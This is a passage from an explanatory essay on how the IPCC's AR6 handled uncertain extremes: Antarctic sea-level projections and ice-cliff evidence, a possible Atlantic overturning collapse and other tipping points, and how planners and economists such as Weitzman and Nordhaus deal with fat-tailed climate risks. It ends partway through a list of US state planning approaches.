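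### Combining projections that disagree

A probability box, or p-box, is the envelope around several competing probability distributions. The IPCC needed one even for its headline range because two large sets of Antarctic simulations, ISMIP6 and LARMIP-2, gave different results. The difference came largely from assumptions about how strongly a warmer ocean melts ice shelves from below. The IPCC could not tell which set was more realistic. The table shows the Antarctic contribution by 2100 under very high emissions.

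| | 17th percentile | Median | 83rd percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIP6 | 0.03 m | 0.08 m | 0.14 m | 0.18 m |
| LARMIP-2 | 0.05 m | 0.15 m | 0.34 m | 0.57 m |
| IPCC's combined estimate | 0.03 m | 0.12 m | 0.34 m | 0.57 m |

The IPCC set the likely range from the lower of the two 17th percentiles to the higher of the two 83rd percentiles, and it averaged the two medians.

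Under either distribution, there is at most a 17% chance of a contribution below 0.03 m and at most a 17% chance of one above 0.34 m. If either distribution is right, the range has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, which is what "likely" means. The chance could be higher. For example, the 95th percentile of ISMIP6 is only 0.18 m, so it gives less than a 5% chance of exceeding 0.34 m.

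A p-box gives a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The chance of exceeding 0.34 m is 17% according to LARMIP-2 and less than 5% according to ISMIP6. Combining these into one number requires deciding how much weight to give each set of simulations. Equal weights give about 9–11%, while giving ISMIP6 nine times the weight of LARMIP-2 yields about 2–6%. The IPCC avoided making that choice, but if both sets of simulations leave out an important process, the true value could lie outside its range far more than a third of the time.

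The IPCC used the same method for the low-confidence projection. These are the 17th–83rd percentile ranges for the total rise under very high emissions:

| Method of projecting the ice sheets | 2100 | 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 0.6–1.0 m | 1.0–1.9 m |
| Ice-cliff model | 0.8–1.2 m | 2.6–4.8 m |
| Structured expert judgement | 0.7–1.6 m | 1.2–2.9 m |
| Envelope | 0.6–1.6 m | 1.0–4.8 m |

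The upper end of the envelope rises from 1.6 m in 2100 to 4.8 m in 2150, but the two figures come from different methods. Experts set the first, and the ice-cliff model sets the second. By 2150, the ice-cliff range does not overlap with the medium-confidence range, so much of the envelope's width comes from disagreement about whether cliffs will collapse.

### Percentiles that are not probabilities

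Under very high emissions, 1.6 m of sea-level rise by 2100 is the 83rd percentile of the experts' distribution, which implies a 17% chance of a higher rise. The probability is lower in the ice-cliff model. The IPCC did not endorse the 17% figure. It labelled values such as 1.6 m as percentiles of the underlying distributions, "not assessed likely ranges", and wrote in Box 9.4 that it could not robustly quantify the likelihood of a higher rise before 2100.

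This was a reasonable compromise, because engineers can test a sea wall design against a rise of 1.6 m or 2.3 m but not against a statement of deep uncertainty. The drawback is that readers can mistake the percentiles for probabilities, and people can easily copy a figure into another document without its caveat.

The Summary for Policymakers may also confuse readers. The IPCC wrote there that a rise "approaching 2 m" by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, but the first figure does not obviously match either 1.6 m or 2.3 m. The IPCC most probably rounded the 83rd percentiles, which are 1.6 m for 2100 and 4.8 m for 2150. The match is closer if the rise is counted from 1900. In a figure for the later Synthesis Report, the IPCC made that conversion by adding 0.158 m, which gives about 1.8 m and 5.0 m. The 95th percentiles of 2.3 m and 5.4 m fit worse, since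 both are already above the figures in the summary. "Approaching 2 m" is not a worst case, because the experts gave about a one-in-twenty chance of more than 2.3 m with 5°C of warming.

### How a very large rise could unfold

In Box 9.4, the IPCC described how sea level could rise far above the likely range by 2100. It argued that the main uncertainty is when such a rise will happen, not whether. It had high confidence that sea level will eventually pass the top of the headline range in any future warming scenario, although this could take centuries or millennia.

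In the storyline, warming is strong and Antarctic ice shelves break up earlier than projected, because meltwater splits them from above and warmer currents melt them from below. The shelves in front of Thwaites and Pine Island, two large glaciers in West Antarctica, could disintegrate this century. That could expose cliffs tall enough to collapse and allow the grounding lines to retreat into deeper basins. The ice would flow even faster if it slid over its bed more easily than it does in most models.

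Some consequences of the ice loss could then speed it up. Fresh meltwater spreads over the ocean surface and reduces mixing, which leaves warmer water against the ice shelves. More sea ice could also form, so that less moist air reaches Antarctica and less snow falls to replace the lost ice. But meltwater can also slow the loss. The IPCC noted elsewhere in the chapter that it cools the air, which reduces melting on top of the shelves.

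In the storyline, Greenland also loses ice faster than expected. Changes in atmospheric circulation could bring more summers like 2019, when Greenland lost more than 500 billion tonnes of ice, a record. Meltwater, dirt and algae darken the surface, which then absorbs more sunlight and melts faster.

One or two Antarctic processes at the top of their plausible ranges, or several moderate changes together, would be enough to cause high-end sea-level rise. The IPCC expected the contributing processes to be strongly correlated because they all depend on how much the planet and the polar regions warm. Bamber and colleagues asked their experts to estimate the same kind of dependence.

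Scientists can also use the storyline to decide where to look for early warnings, and the IPCC considered Thwaites Glacier the ideal place. Tides and channels of warm water are already melting the underside of its floating shelf, which may make the shelf vulnerable to hydrofracturing. The glacier is also retreating towards deeper bedrock and would reach it in about 30 years at the rate observed when the IPCC wrote. The main signs would be the break-up of the shelf, retreat onto the deeper bedrock and faster flow. The IPCC thought scientists might observe such signs within the next few decades.

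The Sixth Assessment Report did not specify how fast Thwaites would have to retreat before planners should respond. The retreat alone would not show which mechanism was causing it. A shrinking ice shelf and a retreating grounding line are consistent with marine ice-sheet instability, which could take centuries to raise sea level by several metres. Cliffs that keep collapsing after the shelf has gone would be better evidence of the faster mechanism, marine ice-cliff instability, but by then there would be less time to prepare.

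### New evidence on ice cliffs

*The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability* (Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations from three ice-sheet models that cast doubt on the most dramatic part of the storyline. The simulations replaced the older rule for cliff collapse with one that other researchers had derived from detailed modelling of how ice bends and breaks. Under the old rule, cliffs begin to fail at 80 m above the water, and their retreat reaches a maximum of 10 m a day at 100 m. Under the new rule, they begin to fail at 135 m and at first retreat by only about 1 m a day, but the rate rises steeply with height and has no maximum.

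In the first experiment, the researchers removed the whole floating shelf of Thwaites at once and used the models to simulate the next 100 years. Only a few parts of the exposed cliff were taller than 135 m, and the ice front stayed close to where it started. In the second, they forced the grounding line to retreat into the deeper basin at 1 km a year for 50 years, then removed the shelf again. Much of the cliff was now tall enough to fail, but it retreated slightly for a couple of years and then stopped.

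The retreat stopped because the ice behind the cliff sped up and stretched. In the first experiment, the flow accelerated by up to 3 km a year, and the ice near the front thinned by more than 100 m a year. The faster flow replaced ice as it broke off, and the thinning lowered the cliff. The ice inland also thins as the front moves towards it, whereas the older argument assumed that a retreating front would always meet thicker ice. Cliffs would have had to break away 25 times faster to cause a runaway retreat.

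Morlighem and colleagues called their experiments worst cases because they removed the shelf instantly and ignored floating debris that might support the cliff. But the developers of the new rule consider it conservative and think real cliffs might fail at lower heights and retreat faster. The models also left out other ways icebergs form. Even so, a factor of 25 is a large margin. Morlighem and colleagues do not conclude that West Antarctica is stable, because their results do not rule out marine ice-sheet instability.

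This evidence affects AR6's projections for the two dates differently. Without the ice-cliff model, the 83rd percentile for 2150 would fall from 4.8 m to 2.9 m, but the one for 2100 would stay at 1.6 m because it comes from the experts.

But the ice-cliff hypothesis may have influenced the experts too. They met in 2018, before lower projections from the ice-cliff model were published, and Bamber and colleagues list ice-cliff instability among the new feedbacks that could speed up ice loss. If the same experts met today, they might give a lower 95th percentile. The experts' estimates and the ice-cliff model were probably not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

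### The very high emissions scenario

Another objection is that the headline figures depend on SSP5-8.5, the very high emissions scenario that Burgess and colleagues reject as implausible. This objection is especially strong for sea level, because both sources for the low-confidence projection give much smaller rises if the world warms less.

DeConto and colleagues projected that limiting warming to 2°C would keep the median Antarctic contribution by 2100 to 0.09 m, about a quarter of their figure for very high emissions. The IPCC concluded that the processes in which it has low confidence have little influence before 2100 under low emissions. That conclusion understates the experts' concern about Greenland. Using their estimates raises the 83rd percentile of total sea-level rise under low emissions from 0.62 m to 0.80 m.

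DeConto and colleagues also simulated 3°C of warming, which they considered consistent with current policies. This case falls between the other two and may be the most useful for planners. The median Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.15 m, and the 90th percentile was 0.33 m. In about a tenth of the simulations, West Antarctica began a major retreat after 2050. These simulations include collapsing ice cliffs, so the newer evidence is a reason to treat them with caution.

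AR6 has no low-confidence projection for intermediate emissions, but Bamber and colleagues estimated the ice sheets' contribution at intermediate temperatures by assuming a linear relationship between their two scenarios. A simple version of that calculation gives a 95th percentile of about 1.1 m for 3°C of warming, compared with 1.78 m for 5°C. This is only a rough guide, because an ice sheet that becomes unstable at a threshold will not respond linearly to warming.

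Kemp and colleagues pointed out that a very sensitive climate could still bring extreme warming under lower emissions, but 5°C by 2100 is far above the very likely range for SSP2-4.5, an intermediate scenario. Publishing a low-confidence range of sea-level rise for such a scenario alongside the one for very high emissions would be better, because planners could then see how much of the danger comes from the ice and how much from the assumed emissions.

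The objection is weaker for longer periods. The IPCC estimates that sea level will rise by 2–6 m over 2,000 years if warming peaks at about 2°C, and by 19–22 m if it peaks at 5°C. Lower emissions would greatly reduce the eventual rise and give people more time to adapt, but sea level would still eventually exceed AR6's headline range for 2100.

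## Collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation and other tipping points

The IPCC published low-confidence figures for extreme sea-level rise, but gave no probability or range for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation. Instead, it stated how confident it was that a collapse would not happen this century and described what would follow if one did.

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface. Around Greenland, the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and sinks, then returns south at depth. The flow is about 20 million cubic metres a second, or 20 sverdrups (Sv), according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Shutdown* (2023). The AMOC keeps north-western Europe several degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. The IPCC describes the Gulf Stream as a combination of the overturning and a horizontal circulation,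 so part of the Gulf Stream would continue if the overturning stopped.

### How fresh water could shut it down

Fresh water is less dense than salt water, so melting ice and heavier rain make it harder for the surface water to sink. Warmer air has a similar effect because, as the website Skeptical Science explains, it reduces the heat that the North Atlantic can lose. The circulation could then weaken itself further:

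1. Less water sinks, so the flow slows.
2. The slower flow brings less salt north.
3. The northern surface water becomes fresher, so even less of it sinks.

In 1961, the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model that this feedback can give the circulation two stable states. A simplified version has one warm box of water and one cold one. The temperature difference drives the flow, and fresh water entering the cold box opposes it. If x is the fraction of the temperature effect that the fresh water cancels, the strength of the flow is 1 − x, and x changes over time as follows:

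dx/dt = f − x·|1 − x|

Here f is the rate at which fresh water enters, and the last term is the rate at which the flow removes it. The circulation is steady when the two rates are equal. While it runs in its normal direction, x lies between 0 and 1, so the removal rate, x(1 − x), cannot exceed 0.25. If f stays above 0.25, fresh water enters faster than the flow can remove it, and the normal circulation collapses into a weak reversed one.

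| Freshwater input (f) | Normal flow | Flow below which the circulation collapses | Time to recover from a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No full recovery |

These numbers are in the model's own units, so they can't be used to locate the real threshold. In the model, the flow can still have half its full strength just before it collapses. Reversing the cause may also fail to restart the circulation. The model's collapsed state is stable whenever f is above zero, so cutting f from 0.26 to 0.16 would not be enough.

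### Thresholds, shocks and speed

In the simple model, the circulation collapses if f slowly rises past 0.25, because the normal state no longer exists above that value. A random shock, such as a few years of unusually heavy melting, can also cause a collapse, even if f then returns to a level that could have sustained the normal flow. Scientists call this second kind of collapse noise-induced tipping. The shock must briefly cut the flow from 0.6 to below 0.4 when f is 0.24, but from 0.8 to below 0.2 when f is 0.16.

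Keeping f below the threshold is safe only if shocks cannot cause a collapse. If they can, there is some chance of collapse in any decade, and that chance grows as f approaches the threshold. McCarthy (2017) noted that simple models such as Stommel's allow random jumps between "on" and "off" states, which do not occur in the more complex models used for the Fifth Assessment Report.

A system can also undergo rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too quickly for it to adjust, even if it could have survived the same change over a longer period. Research from Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that the AMOC may have no fixed temperature at which it collapses, because its survival could depend on how fast the planet warms.

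AR6 defines a tipping point as a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Its authors used the term sparingly. Bob Kopp, an author of the Summary for Policymakers, explained in The News International that the term combines too many ideas, so they focused on specific ones such as abrupt change and irreversibility.

### What three reports concluded

| Report | Collapse before 2100 | Collapse after 2100 |
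|---|---|---|
| Fifth Assessment Report (2013) | Very unlikely | Cannot be excluded if warming is large and sustained |
| Special report on the ocean and frozen regions (2019) | Very unlikely (medium confidence) | By 2300, about as likely as not under high emissions and very unlikely under lower ones (medium confidence) |
| AR6 Summary for Policymakers (2021) | Medium confidence that there will be no abrupt collapse | No verdict |

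All three reports found it very likely that the circulation would weaken this century. In AR6, the IPCC had high confidence in the decline but low confidence in its size.

"Very unlikely" means that the probability of collapse is at most 10%. The 2019 report kept this limit but assigned it only medium confidence, down from high confidence in a chapter of the 2013 report.

AR6 removed the earlier upper limit on the probability of a collapse and instead states "medium confidence that there will not be an abrupt collapse before 2100". This means the IPCC judged that the evidence pointed against a collapse this century, and that this evidence was neither strong nor negligible. The statement does not give a probability, so readers cannot infer that the chance of a collapse is below 10%, or that it is about 50% because the confidence is "medium". It also does not cover a slow decline to almost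 nothing, or a collapse that becomes unavoidable before 2100 but happens later.

The change of wording also does not mean that the IPCC thought the danger had grown. climatetippingpoints.info's *What does the new IPCC report say about climate tipping points* (2021) attributes the medium confidence to weaknesses in the models, which tend to make the circulation too stable and leave out meltwater from Greenland's ice sheet. Both weaknesses could lead the models to understate the risk, so it is reasonable to suspect that the true risk is higher, but nobody can say by how much.

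The new wording follows the IPCC's usual practice of giving a likelihood only when it has high confidence in the finding. The 2019 report made an exception and disclosed it. However, a headline in AR6's Summary for Policymakers made the result less clear by listing "abrupt ocean circulation changes" among "low-likelihood outcomes", a term that the IPCC defines broadly and that covers outcomes whose probability is low or not well known.

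Many readers have added back the likelihood that AR6 left out. Carbon Brief and the SU School for Climate Studies, at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, both report that AR6 considers a collapse "unlikely", which means a probability of 0–33% on the IPCC's scale. The 2021 article from climatetippingpoints.info gives "very unlikely". Likelier, a website that converts published statistics into lifetime risks, cites the IPCC for a probability of 0–10%.

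### What would follow a collapse

The Summary for Policymakers states that if the circulation collapsed, this would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather patterns and the water cycle. For example, the tropical rain belt would move south, the African and Asian monsoons would weaken, Southern Hemisphere monsoons would strengthen, and Europe would become drier.

"Very likely", meaning at least 90%, is the probability of these shifts if the circulation collapses. The overall chance of a collapse causing them is that probability multiplied by the chance of a collapse. It would be 0.9–1% if the chance of a collapse were 1%, and 18–20% if it were 20%. Almost all of the uncertainty is about whether the circulation will collapse.

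The IPCC can be surer of the consequences because much of the evidence for them does not depend on how probable a collapse is. Researchers can force a collapse in a climate model by adding a huge amount of fresh water and study how rainfall changes. They can also examine past periods such as the Younger Dryas, a cold spell about 12,000 years ago.

The evidence from the past has become less clear since AR6. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. They broadly agreed that the evidence for a total collapse in the Younger Dryas is weaker than scientists once thought, although the circulation's strength and structure almost certainly changed.

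AR6 is less consistent about individual consequences. The Summary for Policymakers gives weaker monsoons as an example of what a collapse would very likely cause. The body text of Box TS.3 says only that a collapse "could result in" weaker African and Asian monsoons, and in Box TS.13 the IPCC has high confidence that it "could" weaken them. High confidence that something could happen is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance that it would. A West African government planning for a failed monsoon would need to know which one the IPCC meant.

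The conditional statement also covers only a full collapse. The IPCC's *Figure 6.10*, an infographic from the 2019 report, described the effects of "collapse or substantial weakening" together, including more storms in the eastern North Atlantic and higher sea level on both sides of the ocean. AR6's narrower condition is clearer, but it leaves out the weakening that the IPCC expects. According to Box TS.9 of AR6, if warming stabilised at 1.5°C, 2°C or 3°C, the circulation would likely weaken by about 15%, 20% or 30% over several decades, then recover over several centuries.

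### What later studies found

In 2024, René van Westen and colleagues at Utrecht University made the circulation collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a full climate model. They held greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels and added fresh water to the North Atlantic, raising the rate from zero to 0.66 Sv over 2,200 simulated years. After about 1,750 years, the flow fell from roughly 10 Sv to 2 Sv within a century.

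This showed that a threshold like Stommel's can exist in a complex model. But by the time the circulation collapsed, the added fresh water had reached about 0.5 Sv, roughly thirty times Greenland's record ice loss in 2019 (about 0.016 Sv). Van Westen and colleagues thought that biases in their model made its circulation too stable, and they looked for a warning sign that did not depend on the amount of water added. They found one in the transport of fresh water at the Atlantic's southern boundary. Observations show this transport changing in the same direction as it did before the model's collapse, so they concluded that the real circulation was on course to tip, but they gave no date.

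MacGilchrist and colleagues argue that experiments of this type are probably not enough to settle what will happen. In a warming world, warmer air that reduces the ocean's heat loss may be a more likely trigger than fresh water, and it works differently. They recommend looking for tipping points in simulations with rising carbon dioxide.

In 2025, Jonathan Baker of the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, and colleagues examined 34 climate models under extreme conditions, including an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a large influx of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop completely in any model. As The Guardian's *Total collapse of vital Atlantic currents unlikely this century* explains, this is because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water up to the surface, and water must sink elsewhere to replace it. In almost all the models, some water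 began to sink in the Pacific, but not enough to replace the sinking in the Atlantic.

According to Insurance Journal (2025), Baker considered a collapse this century unlikely, which he called "reassuring", but he still expected the circulation to weaken. The Met Office's *Climate change* presented the study as support for AR6's assessment. The study is good evidence that the winds matter, but weaker evidence about the probability of a collapse, because models that share a flaw, such as leaving out meltwater from Greenland, can all be wrong together.

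Later in 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues studied simulations that continued to 2300 or 2500. The overturning below the surface layer fell to less than 6 Sv in all nine models under very high emissions, and in some simulations with intermediate or low emissions. These shutdowns came after 2100, but the deep winter mixing that feeds the sinking water had already collapsed around the middle of this century. In the weakened state, the ocean north of 45°N released less than a fifth as much heat to the air as it does today.

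Baker's and Drijfhout's results seem to conflict partly because the two studies define collapse differently. Baker and colleagues asked whether any overturning survived, while Drijfhout and colleagues asked whether deep water still formed in the north. A remaining flow of 5 Sv could count as survival in the first study and as a shutdown in the second. The experts who met in June 2026 debated whether to adopt a fixed threshold for "collapse" but did not settle on one.

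They also disagreed about whether the circulation can tip under realistic emissions. Their sharpest disagreement was about whether it has weakened since about 1850. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which the participants agreed is too short to separate the effect of human-caused warming from natural variation. For earlier periods, scientists rely on indirect evidence such as sea-surface temperatures.

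*The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC* (Caesar, 2026) compares several lines of evidence and concludes that they strongly support a past and ongoing slowdown, although its size and timing remain uncertain. This is a firmer view than that of AR6, which had low confidence in estimates of the change over the twentieth century. A slowdown does not show that a collapse is near, since models in which the circulation never collapses also predict a slowdown.

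### Early warnings from slow recovery

In the table for Stommel's model, a small disturbance takes five times as long to fade when f is 0.24 as when it is zero. This effect, called critical slowing down, could in principle warn of an approaching threshold. Random weather constantly disturbs the ocean. If the ocean recovers more slowly, each year's value resembles the previous year's more closely, and the fluctuations grow. In the simple model, the variance of small fluctuations is proportional to the recovery time, so it would also be five times as large.

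In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen found such signals in North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures and extrapolated them to estimate that the circulation would collapse between 2025 and 2095. That range is reliable only if the temperatures track the circulation and the circulation is approaching a threshold of the kind in the simple model.

Boers (2026), in *No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation*, compared the observed temperatures with simulations of 1850–2014 from 27 climate models. The temperature index shows critical slowing down in the observations but in none of the models. Boers argues that nothing else in the models can produce the signal, so the real one probably reflects a change in the circulation, which may be losing stability. This would fit the suspicion that the models are too stable. But the argument only rules out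 causes that the models include. The signal could also come from something they lack, or from a change in how people measured sea temperatures over 160 years.

The experts at the June 2026 workshop broadly agreed that these statistical warnings are "not yet fit for purpose", partly because false alarms are a significant concern. The warnings can also miss a tipping point, because critical slowing down appears when conditions change slowly and the system stays close to its normal state. If conditions change quickly, the system may tip before scientists have enough data to detect a trend. A large shock can also tip a system that is still some way from its threshold and recovers quickly from small disturbances.

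Ricarda Winkelmann, a climate scientist who studies ice sheets, told the IPCC's workshop in Paris in November 2025 that the classical warnings might fail for slow systems such as ice sheets and for rate-induced tipping, which is caused by rapid change. She suggested watching for physical precursors instead, such as enough meltwater on an ice shelf to break it up (proceedings in IPCC, *Progress Reports*, 2026).

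### Has AR6's wording aged well?

The IPCC's medium-confidence judgment that the Atlantic overturning circulation will not collapse before 2100 has mostly held up and needs little revision. No study since 2021 has shown that such a collapse is probable, and Baker's results are evidence against it. But in 2026, leading experts still disagreed about whether the circulation can tip at all under realistic conditions. An upper limit of 10% on the probability of collapse might well be correct, though the IPCC would have struggled to defend it with high confidence.

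The cut-off at 2100 now looks less sound. If Drijfhout and colleagues are right, the deep mixing could fail within the lifetimes of people alive today, starting a shutdown that finishes in the next century. AR6's sentence would still be true, but readers who were reassured by it would have been misled. The Summary for Policymakers would have been more useful with an updated version of the 2019 report's warning that a collapse by 2300 was about as likely as not under high emissions.

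The wording also left too much for readers to work out. The IPCC could have added one sentence stating that it had not assessed a probability, which would have made it harder to read "medium confidence" as "very unlikely".

### The Amazon, permafrost and other abrupt changes

Box TS.9 of AR6 surveys other parts of the climate system that might change abruptly or irreversibly. The IPCC found no evidence of abrupt change in projections of global temperature for the next century, but it could not rule out abrupt responses or tipping points at the regional scale.

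The Amazon rainforest helps sustain itself because moisture from its trees falls again as rain further inland. This recycled moisture supplies up to a third of the forest's rainfall, according to the 2021 article from climatetippingpoints.info. If drought or deforestation removes enough trees, the remaining forest may become too dry to survive. In Box TS.9, the IPCC states with low confidence that continued deforestation and warming raise the probability of the Amazon tipping into a dry state this century.

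Permafrost, or permanently frozen ground, releases carbon dioxide and methane as it thaws. The same article gives AR6's estimate as about 18 billion tonnes of carbon, released as carbon dioxide, by 2100 for each degree of warming, with a range of 3–41 billion. People emit around 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The estimate is for a gradual release, and most models leave out abrupt thaw, which could add to it. The IPCC was more certain about methane locked in ice-like deposits under the seabed and in deep permafrost, which it judged very unlikely to noticeably change the course of emissions this century.

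### Plans for the next assessment

Scientists at the November 2025 workshop also proposed replacing the IPCC's term "low-likelihood, high-impact" and redefining abrupt change, tipping points and cascading impacts (those that trigger further impacts in nature or society). AR6 defines a change as abrupt if it is much faster than is typical of the system's history. The participants objected that "typical" is ambiguous and that the historical record may be too sparse. They preferred to call a change abrupt if the system's response accelerates out of proportion to what is driving it.

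They also wanted to define a tipping system instead of a tipping point, since some systems have several thresholds. Their draft describes a tipping system as a component of the Earth system that, once it crosses a critical threshold, undergoes self-reinforcing changes that are abrupt or "not reversible on human timescales". This definition can cover tipping caused by random shocks if "threshold" also refers to the state of the system. In the simple model with f at 0.24, the relevant threshold would then be a flow of 0.4, not a freshwater input of 0.25.

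Several recommendations in the IPCC proceedings would extend AR6's conditional statement. Authors would compare worlds with and without a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, and add the regional consequences to the IPCC's online atlas. They would write storylines that trace how a collapse would affect food, health and economies. To look for noise-induced tipping, they would examine individual simulations as well as averages, since an average can hide a collapse that occurs in only one run.

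Several countries had asked for a special report on tipping points. Instead, the Seventh Assessment Report will be the first to have a chapter on them, though governments still dispute its timetable. Its authors submitted a very early draft in February 2026. They can draw on an assessment by more than 75 scientists for the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates international climate research, and on a project that tests many models for tipping under the same conditions. The workshop's sessions on communication did not settle what to tell people who ask when such events might happen, or how likely they are.

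## How coastal planners use a high-end figure that has no agreed probability

Coastal engineers have to choose a height for a sea wall even though the IPCC gave no likelihood for the extreme rises in its low-confidence projection. In a cost-benefit analysis, they would compare the expected loss from flooding with the cost of protection. Calculating the expected loss requires a single probability distribution, but several exist for sea level and they disagree. Some economists think the method can fail even with a single distribution, if its tail is fat enough.

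### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the "dismal theorem". It concerns how much a society should give up today to be sure of one extra unit of consumption in the future. Under his assumptions, there is no upper limit. The main ones are:

- People do not know how widely outcomes can vary, and have to estimate this from a finite amount of evidence.
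- Nothing they knew beforehand rules out a very wide spread.
- People are averse to risk, so an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them the poorer they are, without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing sets a firm limit on losses.

The first two assumptions fatten the tail. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that under a normal distribution, an outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean has a 0.13% chance. That figure assumes people know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from ten observations, the chance rises to about 0.7%, and the chance of an outcome more than five standard deviations above the mean is roughly a thousand times what it would be if they knew the true value. More observations narrow the gap, but far enough into the tail, extreme outcomes are always much more probable than the normal distribution implies.

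The other two assumptions make the harm from tail outcomes large. In this invented example, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c², where c is the fraction of today's consumption that remains.

| Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Probability, fatter tail | Probability × value | Probability, thinner tail | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
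| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The total levels off at about 1.1 with the thinner tail but grows without limit with the fatter one, because each new row adds ten times as much as the one before. In Weitzman's model, the probabilities far out in the tail shrink even more slowly than those in the fatter tail here.

Weitzman did not think a society should pay an infinite price, so he made the total finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value people place on the survival of civilisation. But the total then depends heavily on the minimum, and nobody knows where to set it. With the fatter tail, the total is 1 if the table stops at 10% of today's consumption and 111 if it stops at 0.1%.

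To apply this to the climate, Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of climate sensitivity and allowed for extra greenhouse gases from thawing soils and the seabed. He put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at 5%, and of more than 20°C at 1%, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". The IPCC's later assessment left a chance of only about 5% that climate sensitivity is above 5°C, although that figure excludes the extra gases.

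### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed this argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Both tails in the table count as fat by a common definition, but only one gives an unlimited total, so a fat tail alone doesn't guarantee that result.

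Nordhaus also rejected Weitzman's assumption that ruin is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in a hundred billion billion. He thought that real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive.

Some of Nordhaus's objections were empirical. He argued that averaging the upper limits of separate studies exaggerates the tail, and he used ice-core records to propose a ceiling of about 12°C for climate sensitivity. Weitzman had anticipated such a ceiling and replied that the damage from that much warming would still be almost unbounded, because nobody knows how bad it would be. Nordhaus also examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that they were frequent, but that very large ones were too rare to meet the theorem's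 conditions at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because a country that collapses can still get food and aid from abroad.

Nordhaus's most useful point for planners is that the theorem contains no policy choice. The largest asteroids might dominate the expected loss, yet if no policy could stop them, they would be irrelevant to how much anyone should spend. He suggested testing whether a decision changes as rarer events are included. For example, a city might ban building within 100 m of a fault after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. It could then repeat the analysis with the threshold lowered to 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. Cost-benefit analysis still works if the distance levels off, but there is no best policy if it keeps growing, to 200 m, 400 m, 1,000 m and so on. Nordhaus had found no clear case of such continued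 growth, but he thought tail events deserved careful attention and included "robotic enslavement" among his examples.

The two economists later moved closer together. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the mathematics, and Nordhaus concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that no universal rule determines when to use cost-benefit analysis. The tail can matter a great deal even if the expected loss is finite. The economist John Quiggin estimated that outcomes the IPCC would call "extremely unlikely" (a probability of at most 5%) account for around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change. In *Why Extremely Unlikely Climate Events Matter* (2018), he pointed out that most of the risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are also this unlikely in any given year.

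The main obstacle for someone designing a sea wall is that the available distributions disagree and nobody knows how much weight to give each of them. The dismal theorem is a lesser obstacle. Weitzman exempted risks that affect only a small part of a society's wealth, since these limit the possible loss, and a flooded city would be a terrible but limited loss.

### Choosing a plan instead of a forecast

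Decision-making under deep uncertainty is a family of methods for this situation. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for a plan that performs acceptably in most of them, even if it is not the best in any. They also design plans that can be changed as evidence arrives. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) contrasts this with "predict-then-act", in which experts agree on a forecast and then choose the best response to it. Experts using that approach may be tempted to sound more certain than they are.

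People can also agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. An engineer who expects Antarctic ice cliffs to collapse and one who doesn't might both want to reserve land behind a sea wall. The Dutch government uses such methods for flood protection and water supply, as do regional flood managers in New Zealand. The US federal government worked with seven states to find ways to make the Colorado River's water supply less vulnerable.

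These methods still require information about extremes, and planners have often misunderstood what the IPCC gave them.

### How planners read earlier ranges

Before national and local governments set a design height, regional experts usually adapt the IPCC's projections, and officials then reduce the results to a few figures for planners. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023), Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues traced what was lost in these steps. Many of them had worked on AR6's sea-level chapter.

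Of five regional assessments that used the Fifth Assessment Report's figures without an IPCC author to help interpret them, four treated its likely range for sea-level rise as having a 90% chance of containing the true rise. The other used the IPCC's standard definition, at least 66%. None used the intended meaning, which was about 66%. The mistake was understandable, because the likely range was the models' 5th–95th percentile range, assigned a lower probability to allow for what the models might be missing. A planner who read the range as 90% would have put the chance of a rise above it at about 5%, when the intended figure was about 17%.

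The assessments also made little use of the report's warning about Antarctica. Four of the five considered extra ice loss, but only one cited the IPCC's statement that a collapse could add several tenths of a metre to sea level.

American states tried several ways to present the same uncertainty:

- California published percentiles and a separate extreme scenario called H++. State officials then drew boxes around columns of the table. They recommended the 83rd percentile for projects that could tolerate risk and H++ for those that could tolerate very little.
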